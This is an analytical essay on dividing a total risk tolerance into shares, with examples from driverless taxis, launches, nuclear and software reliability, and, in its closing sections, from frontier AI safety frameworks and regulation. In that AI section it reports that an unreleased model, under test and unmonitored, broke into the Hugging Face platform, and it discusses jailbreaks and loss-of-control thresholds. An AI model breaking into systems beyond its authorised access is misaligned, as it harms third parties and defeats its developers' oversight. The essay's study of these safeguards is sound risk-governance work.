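Compensation could justify a larger share of the risk for the group that receives it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* lists questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it and whether compensation could make the distribution fairer. For example, the taxi company might pay for safer crossings near schools. If the crossings prevented one child's death a year from other traffic, the taxis could cause up to one a year without raising the total number of child deaths. But the taxis might kill different children from those the crossings saved, and no payment can compensate a child who has died. This seems a reason to combine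 compensation with a limit on each person's risk.

Hansson also asks whether the people at risk have a say in the decision and access to the relevant information. If consent matters, passengers may accept a higher limit for themselves, but people on the street haven't agreed to the risk, and young children can't consent. One way to protect them is to forbid any increase in their existing risk. Reed and colleagues (2021) quote a similar minimum from a report for the European Commission, which says that automated vehicles should not increase the harm to their users or to other road users above a benchmark for each group based on conventional driving. If human drivers would kill children at 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on the same streets, that figure becomes the limit for children, however safe the taxis are for adults.

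A small increase in the risk to passengers may be enough to protect others. In simulations described in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), increasing a car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% reduced the risk to other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

### The reserve

A company that allocates its whole risk budget has no margin if an estimate proves too low or a new kind of accident appears. If the taxi company keeps a fifth of its limit in reserve, the least-cost shares fall to 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the cost rises by €1.8 million. ENW's standard budget for levees assigns 24% to water coming over the top, 24% to seepage that washes sand from under the levee, and 30% to "other" causes of flooding.

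Engineers can keep the reserve in one place or build a margin into each share. SaRS recommends including spare capacity in the specifications for individual items to allow for shortfalls. A central reserve is more flexible. The taxi company's reserve of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would cover a doubling of adult pedestrian deaths if kept in one place, but dividing it in proportion to the shares would leave a margin of only 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ for those deaths.

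Neither arrangement protects against a mistake that affects every estimate. If all three rates are twice as high as the company believes, the total is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, well above the limit. Absorbing such an error would require a reserve of half the budget. Reserves for estimation errors and for unlisted incidents should be separate, or a project with poor estimates may use up both.

### Who may move a share

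BMW's engineers move shares between scenarios as they learn more, and ENW allows departures from its standard budget if the total stays within 100%. Such moves can change who gets hurt without increasing the total. Moving 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of the taxis' total from people in other vehicles to children kills 0.3 more children a year.

It makes sense to let engineers move shares among incident types that affect the same group, and to require approval from outside the project when a move would shift risk to a different group. Approval should also depend on evidence that risk from the incident type with the reduced share will stay within the new limit. If the types differ in severity, the amount moved has to be calculated from the contribution table.

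A regulator can cap the total risk and allow transfers between hazards within it, as American rules for space launches do. The rules used to limit falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast separately, each to 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties per launch. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three combined. A launch with 80 × 10⁻⁶ from debris and 5 × 10⁻⁶ from each of the others would have failed under the old rules but passes under the new one. The change also loosened the total, because the old limits added up to 90 × 10⁻⁶, while the new one is rounded to one significant digit and so allows launches up to 149 × 10⁻⁶.

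The FAA kept its separate limits on the risk to any one person. For expendable rockets, the limit is one in a million for each hazard. The rocket maker Orbital Sciences wanted a limit based on the highest risk that earlier launches had imposed on anyone. The FAA replied that a few thousand launches without a casualty were what one would expect at a risk of one in a million, and did not justify a looser limit.

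An operator may also ask to split a budget in order to enlarge it. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* concerns Starship flights that almost reach orbit, for which one limit of 10⁻⁴ covers both launch and re-entry. SpaceX asked for 10⁻⁴ for each phase, which would double the permitted total to 2 × 10⁻⁴. It needed the FAA's permission because the change would raise the total as well as divide it.

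### Unused shares

People may come to treat a limit as an amount of risk they are entitled to use. Suppose the finished taxis cause 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour in collisions with other vehicles, well below the share of 1.25 × 10⁻⁸. A manager could let them follow other cars more closely to save time, until the death rate reached that share. The fleet would still comply, but about 0.2 more people would die each year.

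The usual reply is that a company can have both a limit and a duty to reduce risk further, as under ALARP. If the taxis run for ten years, the least-cost formula implies that preventing one more death costs about €270,000 once the fleet is at its limit. A company that valued preventing a death at €2 million would keep reducing the total risk to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 7.5 times below the limit. The manager would also have to show that the benefits of closer following outweighed the deaths it caused.

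The duty works only if somebody checks the company's cost estimates, since a company that wants to stop improving early can exaggerate the cost of the next improvement. If a regulator instead lowered each share to the rate the company has achieved, engineers who expected this would have a reason to hide the unused part of their share or delay improvements. They would have less reason to do so if the unused part returned to the reserve, for use only when someone finds a new hazard.

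## Checking that the shares add up and are kept

Once a company has assigned the shares, it needs evidence that each source of harm stays within its share and that all of them together stay within the total. Adding the rates is easy, but the estimates are harder to defend, because many of them assume that barriers fail independently and some of the rates are too low to observe.

### What happens when incidents are linked

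Average rates can be added even when incidents share a cause, but a shared cause affects how the harm is spread over time. Suppose two fleets each cause an average of three deaths a year. In the first, people die one at a time in unrelated crashes. In the second, a software fault kills 30 people in a day about once every ten years, and nobody dies otherwise. Both fleets use the same amount of a risk budget. But the first has a 5% chance of a year without deaths, while the second has a 90% chance, so one year without deaths gives almost no evidence about the second fleet's average.

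Adding probabilities is also safe when events are linked, as long as the analyst treats the sum as a ceiling. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* uses the Bonferroni inequality, under which the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The paper's example is a plate of ice falling from a lorry. An automated car may follow too closely because it can't detect the ice on the lorry's roof, or it may detect the falling plate and swerve badly. Either mistake can lead to the ice hitting the car, so the analyst has to count both.

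The paper criticises ISO 21448 for a worked example that leaves out this step. The example derives a limit for one dangerous behaviour as if no other behaviour could cause the same harm. If an engineer did this separately for both mistakes with the ice, the car could cause twice as much harm as the limit allows.

### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of barriers is riskier because one cause can disable several barriers, as when a flood knocks out two pumps in the same basement. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such common-cause failures can cancel the benefit of having backups.

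IEC 61508 suggests a simple correction, the beta-factor model. Engineers assume that a fraction β of each barrier's failures come from causes that disable all the barriers at once. If each of two barriers fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³. If the barriers were independent, the probability of both failing would be only 10⁻⁴. The table shows what happens when engineers try to improve the design.

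| Design | Independent barriers | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two barriers that each fail 1% of the time | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Three barriers that each fail 1% of the time | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Two barriers that each fail 0.1% of the time | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

A third barrier of the same kind adds almost no protection, because the shared causes disable it too. Separating the original two enough to cut β to 1% would help more, lowering the probability that both fail to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

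The value of β is hard to know. The US nuclear industry has the longest record, and *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a national database with events going back to 1980. Analysts now exclude events before 1997, because common-cause failures became much rarer over those years and the old events would distort today's estimates. Two analysts classify each event and other experts review the results, but Ma and colleagues write that deciding what counts as a common-cause failure still depends partly on engineering judgement. Nuclear analysts mostly use more detailed models than the beta factor, such as the alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often a failure event involves one component, two components, three and so on.

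Software is worse in this respect, because copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write different versions and combine the outputs by voting. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

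Separately written versions of a program can fail together because different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give another reason, which applies even if the teams share no habits: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of those but never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, because both fail only on the hard inputs.

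### How doubt uses up a budget

An engineer may also be unsure which of several rates is the true one. Suppose the engineer is 90% confident that an incident type causes 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysis has missed something and the rate is 10⁻⁶. The expected rate is

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

This expected rate is a hundred times the engineer's best guess and slightly more than the European total for everything that can go wrong. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Improving the design so that the best guess falls to 10⁻¹⁰ would lower the expected rate by less than 1%, whereas evidence that raised confidence from 90% to 99% would cut it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

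The result also depends on how a regulator words the requirement. With a limit of 10⁻⁸, this incident type passes if the regulator asks for 90% confidence that the rate is below the limit, but fails by a factor of ten if the regulator asks for the expected rate to be below it. A budget that limits the average number of deaths should use the expected rate, because that average includes the deaths that would occur if the engineer is wrong.

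In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue for treating confidence formally, because engineers can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. Without an estimate of how bad things could be if the claim is false, a cautious engineer has to assume a much higher failure probability than the one claimed. For example, an engineer who is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but can't rule out that it never works, has to assume a failure probability of about one in 100.

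Experience can remove some of the doubt quickly. If the true rate in the first example were 10⁻⁶, three million hours would pass without a death only 5% of the time. After three million hours without a death, the engineer's 10% doubt shrinks to about 0.6%, and the expected rate falls to 6.5 × 10⁻⁹. This works because the feared rate was high enough to make a death likely in that time. If the engineer had instead feared a rate of 10⁻⁷, the same three million hours would have reduced the doubt very little.

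### When the analysis itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to catastrophes that scientists consider almost impossible. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

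A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly. To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues suggest considering separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. For example, an asteroid forecast could use sound physics but leave out the gravitational pull of another planet.

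One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower. They reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the problem has no solution, since every argument might be flawed. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong, although this brings back the problem of showing that the two are independent.

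The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If that were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be only two in a billion. Most flaws are small, and a rounding error doesn't make a disaster likely. The formula therefore can't supply a better estimate by itself, but it shows that an analyst can't defend a tiny figure without considering what happens if the analysis is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* used the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the same argument, notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support.

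### How many hours a low rate needs

If deaths occur at an average rate λ, the probability of no deaths in t hours is e^(−λt), which is 5% when λt is about 3. A fleet with a death rate above 3/t would therefore have at least one death in t hours more than 95% of the time. If a fleet runs for t hours without a death, statisticians call 3/t the 95% upper bound on its death rate.

To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour in this way, a company needs 3 × 10⁷ hours without a death, which the fleet of 10,000 cars drives in one year. For an incident type with 1% of the total, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the company needs 3 × 10⁹ hours, or a hundred years of driving by the same fleet.

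The test is also hard to pass. A fleet three times safer than the limit would still have a 63% chance of at least one death during that year. After one death, the company would need about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours in total to show the same thing.

Checking the total is much easier than checking the shares. If nobody dies in 3 × 10⁷ hours, the total rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence, whatever the number of incident types. But if 100 types have equal shares, the bound for each type is also 10⁻⁷, a hundred times its limit of 10⁻⁹. Adding the hundred bounds would give 10⁻⁵, which is far too pessimistic because the same hours without a death are evidence about every type. So a company can confirm its total directly while most of its shares are still estimates.

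### Why testing falls short

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see the first failure.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. They found that if the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each successive bug takes longer to find, and removing it lowers the failure probability by less.

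According to Littlewood and Strigini, if engineers know only that a program has run for t hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To expect a billion hours without failure, they would have to watch it run that long first. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as the developer's record. But even if a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and engineers had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next system fails to meet its target is still about 8%. Mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of errors, but they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings that may be wrong.

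In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), the same two researchers looked back at their argument and thought it still held. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that marks the results can be trusted. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was allowed at most one failure in ten million demands, and the proposed next design at most one in a billion.

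They also rejected the idea of one fixed limit to what engineers can show, since a few lines of code are easier to assess than an air traffic system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that measuring software reliability won't always be practical, but demonstrates that it is possible in at least one useful case. A company that only follows a standard could then miss affordable ways to reduce risk.

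### Testing parts, counting near misses and watching the fleet

One way engineers can work with less data is BMW's approach of testing redundant parts separately and multiplying their failure probabilities. This cut the hypothetical test for blocked lanes from 100 million hours to about 120,000. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for instead building the car and then driving it until there is enough data.

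This requires independence, which is as hard to test as the original requirement. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the pair instead failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test it for a hundred years and probably never see a joint failure. BMW would need six million encounters without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that shared causes alone stay within the blocked-lane limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

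The reply is stronger for BMW's sensors than for software versions, because radar, cameras and lidar detect objects by different physical means. Fog that blinds a camera has much less effect on radar. Engineers therefore have reason to expect that the sensors will rarely fail together, but they can't measure how rarely.

Near misses provide more data than deaths because they are more common. If one near miss in 1,000 is fatal, a share of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour allows 10⁻⁶ near misses per hour, or 30 a year for the example fleet, which a company can count. Ciuffo and colleagues describe one way to find more, which is to replay recordings of whole trips through the current software, pick out moments when the car came close to failing a safety criterion, and vary those moments in simulation. As with the contribution table, the result is only as accurate as the assumed ratio.

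Monitoring the fleet after launch provides the most realistic evidence, but the public bears the risk while the company collects it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software correction can introduce a new fault, and that the corrected software must run for a long time before engineers can be confident that it didn't. If the example fleet gets new software every month, each version runs for 2.5 million hours. A month without deaths gives an upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 12 times the European total. The company can use its experience with earlier versions only if it can argue that the update didn't make the car less safe.

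Littlewood and Strigini say that when no method provides enough evidence, the remaining options are to use the system with limited confidence, not to use it, or to set a looser limit at first. They would rather people make this choice openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, than overstate the technical evidence.

### Two passages about adding in the EU guidance

The European Commission's guidance on automated vehicles seems inconsistent about whether a manufacturer may add up risks. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that combining the residual risks of all relevant scenarios gives a "global residual risk", which the manufacturer compares with a threshold such as 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A page later, they write that "simply adding residual risks up" to judge whether the total is acceptable is unsuitable and can lead to wrong conclusions.

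A risk budget weights each scenario by how often it occurs, and Ciuffo and colleagues require such weights when they describe testing by simulation.

They don't say what goes wrong with simple addition, but a manufacturer might add test results without weighting them by how often the car meets each scenario. Suppose a car fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with fallen trees and in one of every 100,000 encounters with cyclists. If it meets a cyclist every hour and a fallen tree every 100,000 hours, cyclists account for 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and trees for only 10⁻⁸, even though the car is a hundred times more likely to fail in an encounter with a tree. Scenarios can also overlap, as rain and darkness do, so that one crash counts twice.

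The sentences around the warning suggest a different concern. According to them, the remaining risks mostly arise in unusual, rare conditions, and a valid method has to account for this. A sum of known scenarios leaves out unforeseen ones, which is why the quantitative risk norm has a row for "other incidents". Estimates for rare conditions are also the least certain, so the total may look much more precise than it is. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend supporting the numbers with qualitative arguments, and note that the EU has little experience estimating the risk from deliberate attacks on automated vehicles.

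An acceptable total can also include a single scenario whose risk is unacceptable. In addition to meeting the overall criteria, ISO 21448 requires that no known scenario creates an unreasonable risk for particular road users.

The two passages are compatible if the manufacturer weights its scenarios, keeps them from overlapping, allows for unknown ones and treats the result as one piece of evidence. But under the current wording, a manufacturer could cite the warning as a reason not to calculate a total. That would defeat the purpose of the threshold, because nobody can compare a list of separate risks with a single limit.

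### When a source exceeds its share

It can be hard to tell whether a source has exceeded its share. A single death is weak evidence, even for an incident type with a limit of 10⁻⁹, which should cause only 0.03 deaths a year in the example fleet. If the company has 100 such types, all exactly at their limits, at least one type will have a death in 95% of years. Two separate fatal crashes of the same type in one year are much stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce such a pair among the 100 types only about once in 23 years.

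Knowing why incidents happened is usually more informative than counting them. EU rules require manufacturers to report serious crashes without delay. For problems that may need a remedy, Ciuffo and colleagues expect the manufacturer to identify the root cause and any correction within a month. Every year, the manufacturer must also show that the cars perform no worse on the road than it predicted in its pre-launch assessment.

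The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, recalculates the risk when inspectors find a defective safeguard. Its analysts raise the failure probability of the defective part and the probability that its backups have the same defect. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%, finding one broken raises the chance that the other is broken from 1% to about 11%. The NRC reports that this second adjustment often accounts for much of the increase in risk.

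If the recalculated rate is too high, the operator can repair the fault, add a barrier, restrict the system to safer conditions or shut it down. The operator can also cover the excess from the reserve or from another source's unused share, which makes sense when the original estimate was slightly too low and the operator understands why. This is a poor response to an unexplained failure, because nobody yet knows how large the excess is.

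The American telephone network is a documented example, although its limit was on lost service, not deaths. Bell telephone switches reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until the large outage of 15 January 1990, according to Littlewood and Strigini. That day, a fault in a recent software update made switches across AT&T's long-distance network restart repeatedly, with each restart triggering others in neighbouring switches. The disruption lasted about nine hours, and a switch that was out of service for one of them used up 20 years of its allowance. AT&T's engineers reduced the number of messages between switches until the network settled, then went back to an earlier version of the software. Moving allowances between switches would not have helped, because they all had the same fault.

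## The risk limits AI developers and regulators set today

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish limits on risk. Most of these limits apply to what a model can do, and few cap how often it may cause harm. Twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A typical framework covers a few domains, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated AI research and loss of control. In each domain the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it must add safeguards.

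### OpenAI's thresholds and tiers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, the same condition already applies during development. An internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

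In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts models into three tiers in most of these domains. For cyberattacks, a tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources. A tier 2 model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and manipulation has none yet.

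OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm in every domain except manipulation. But its rules for accepting the remaining risk don't specify an acceptable probability. They cover each domain separately, with no total across domains and no provision for offsetting a higher risk in one with a lower risk in another.

A security breach soon tested the older framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, and the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. The case shows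 that safeguards tied to a model's capability come too late if the company underestimates that capability.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, cited the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level.

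OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The company was then still working on a framework for them.

### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) and grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The table gives some of the results in per cent.

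| Framework | Identifying risks | Setting and applying limits | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median of all twelve | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

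A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would improve least at setting and applying limits, because no company does this well.

None of the companies expressed its acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability, though several defined severe harm. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, while OpenAI's was thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models, which it called exploratory. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions).

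These scores grade written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, and another group's assessment placed Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that had earlier proposed the risk management framework behind their criteria. They disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The absence of acceptable probabilities doesn't depend on how the scores are weighted, but later frameworks may include them. Anthropic, for example, replaced the policy in the study with a new version in February 2026.

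### What the EU and California require

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the code requires criteria for accepting risk, with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that a model improves after the assessment, that tests miss some of what it can do, and that people get around the safeguards.

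A developer may express its risk estimates under the code as numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". A margin is easy to calculate with numbers. If the limit is a 1% chance a year and the estimate could be three times too low, the developer has to keep its estimate below 0.33%. A developer that uses tiers can move a model up a tier when in doubt, as OpenAI has done with models it could not show were below a threshold.

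California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's 2026 framework, which serves this purpose, includes foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. A model that contributed to one death a day in separate incidents would contribute to 365 deaths a year without reaching that threshold.

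The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a broken promise to keep a risk below 1% a year would be easier to detect than a broken promise to "sufficiently minimize" it.

These rules supply several parts of a quantitative risk norm. California's law provides a severity class, and the EU code adds a duty to set a limit with a margin. Developers' domains can serve as rough incident types, but they overlap. The Hugging Face break-in was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so an analyst who added the two domains would count it twice. The rules still lack a maximum frequency, which the EU code permits but does not require.

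### For and against capability thresholds

Developers have good reasons to prefer capability thresholds. They can test before release whether a model writes working attack code, but they can't observe how often criminals will use it to shut down a hospital. There are hardly any past cases of loss of control from which to estimate a rate. Risk scores can also hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, as Ziosi and colleagues warn, and the safety studies after the Buncefield fire showed how easily companies reach a numerical target by choosing favourable assumptions. A capability threshold also lets a developer act early. OpenAI paused its largest training run over Astra without first having to agree on the probability of a cyberattack.

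The main argument against capability thresholds is that a model's capability shows only that harm is possible. The likelihood of harm also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well their targets are defended. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds often neglect these factors, which makes it harder to justify any particular safeguard. Capability tests also provide little information about some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights.

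The problem is clearest when models receive different numbers of malicious requests. Suppose two models are in the same tier, and each model's safeguards fail against one malicious request in 10,000. One model receives 1,000 malicious requests a year and the other receives a million. Both models meet the same rule, but the safeguards fail about once in ten years for the first model and about 100 times a year for the second.

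Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly limits risk, for example by capping how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to assess reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set risk thresholds.

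A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to act, but still needs a risk limit to work out how strong the safeguards must be. Even a rough limit would have shown that the two models above need very different safeguards. BMW's engineers similarly used both letter grades and numerical limits.

### Spending a total tolerance on capabilities

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a risk budget. They start with a risk tolerance, the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, preferably stated as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer can instead limit the probability of a described event, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic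 process. Until regulators do, developers should set it themselves, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

The developer may then divide the tolerance among different capabilities. Experts advise on the shares, considering each capability's expected benefits, the company's priorities and the model's purpose. A company that wants its model to be especially good at programming could give a larger share to cyberattacks, since programming skill also helps attackers.

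To turn a share into a requirement, Campos and colleagues pair a key risk indicator with a key control indicator. The risk indicator measures something that stands in for the risk, usually a capability, and the control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold, or development stops until it does. Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must protect it against theft at a specified security level to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

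Any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determine the third. Suppose the cyberattack share allows 0.01 major attacks a year, and a model that scores 60% on the risk indicator would lead to 0.1 a year without safeguards. The safeguards then have to prevent 90% of the attacks. If a later model scores 80% and would lead to 0.4 attacks a year, they have to prevent 97.5%. If the best available safeguards prevent only 95%, the developer must either hold the model back or raise the cyberattack share to 0.02 and take the difference from the shares of other capabilities. Campos and colleagues expect safeguards to be the fixed quantity in practice, because few exist for the most serious risks. Developers would then mainly have to limit capabilities.

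Developers would need control indicators for three kinds of safeguard:

- containment, such as security against theft of the model
- deployment measures, for which an indicator could be the number of jailbroken conversations a month
- assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so.

As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave high confidence for large language models, so the developer of a very capable model might have no way to meet the third requirement. The Cybench example covers only the first, since security against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing the model. Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for changes outside the model, such as criminals using AI more often, because these can use up a share even if the model stays the same.

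The proposal's weakest point is the estimate that connects a test score to a rate of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking panels of experts which tasks a model would have to be able to do before it raised a criminal group's chance of success by, for example, ten percentage points. They admit that current methods make such links hard to establish, although researchers have since built quantitative models of several kinds of cyberattack.

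AI risk limits also lack a common unit. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring cyber risk in economic damage and biological risk in casualties, but a developer can't shift part of its risk budget from one to the other without deciding how many dollars of damage equal a death. It could keep a separate budget for each kind of harm, as carmakers do for each severity class, but it would then have to check any increase in a capability against every budget. Multiplying probability by severity also gives no extra weight to large accidents, which is a disputed choice. It treats a 1% chance of $500 million in damage as equal to a 0.1% chance of $5 billion.

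Dividing the tolerance by expected benefit could be unfair, because the people who benefit from a capability may not be the people it harms. This rule gives the largest share to the capability that people value most, whereas the least-cost rule gives it to the harm that is most expensive to prevent. Programmers and their employers would gain most from a model that writes better code, but patients could suffer if criminals used it to attack a hospital. The company would also be judging the benefits of its own product. Requiring outside approval to move tolerance between groups would make sense here, as it did for the driverless taxis.

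Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is easy to misapply because it covers each failure condition, not the whole aircraft. Campos and colleagues present it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and Ziosi and colleagues describe it in a similar way.

### A budget for datasets, hardware and models

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the budget by component. They define an AI system's risk as its expected harm, meaning the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. They then split it approximately into three parts:

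R ≈ R(datasets) + R(hardware) + R(models)

Each part has its own limit, and the three limits add up to the total budget. Banerjee and Raju point out that a system can stay within the total while one part exceeds its limit. Suppose the limits, in any unit of expected harm, are 2 for datasets, 3 for hardware and 5 for models, and the estimated risks are 4, 1 and 4. The total risk of 9 is within the budget of 10, but the dataset risk is twice its limit. CENTRY therefore checks each part separately and treats any excess as a reason to intervene.

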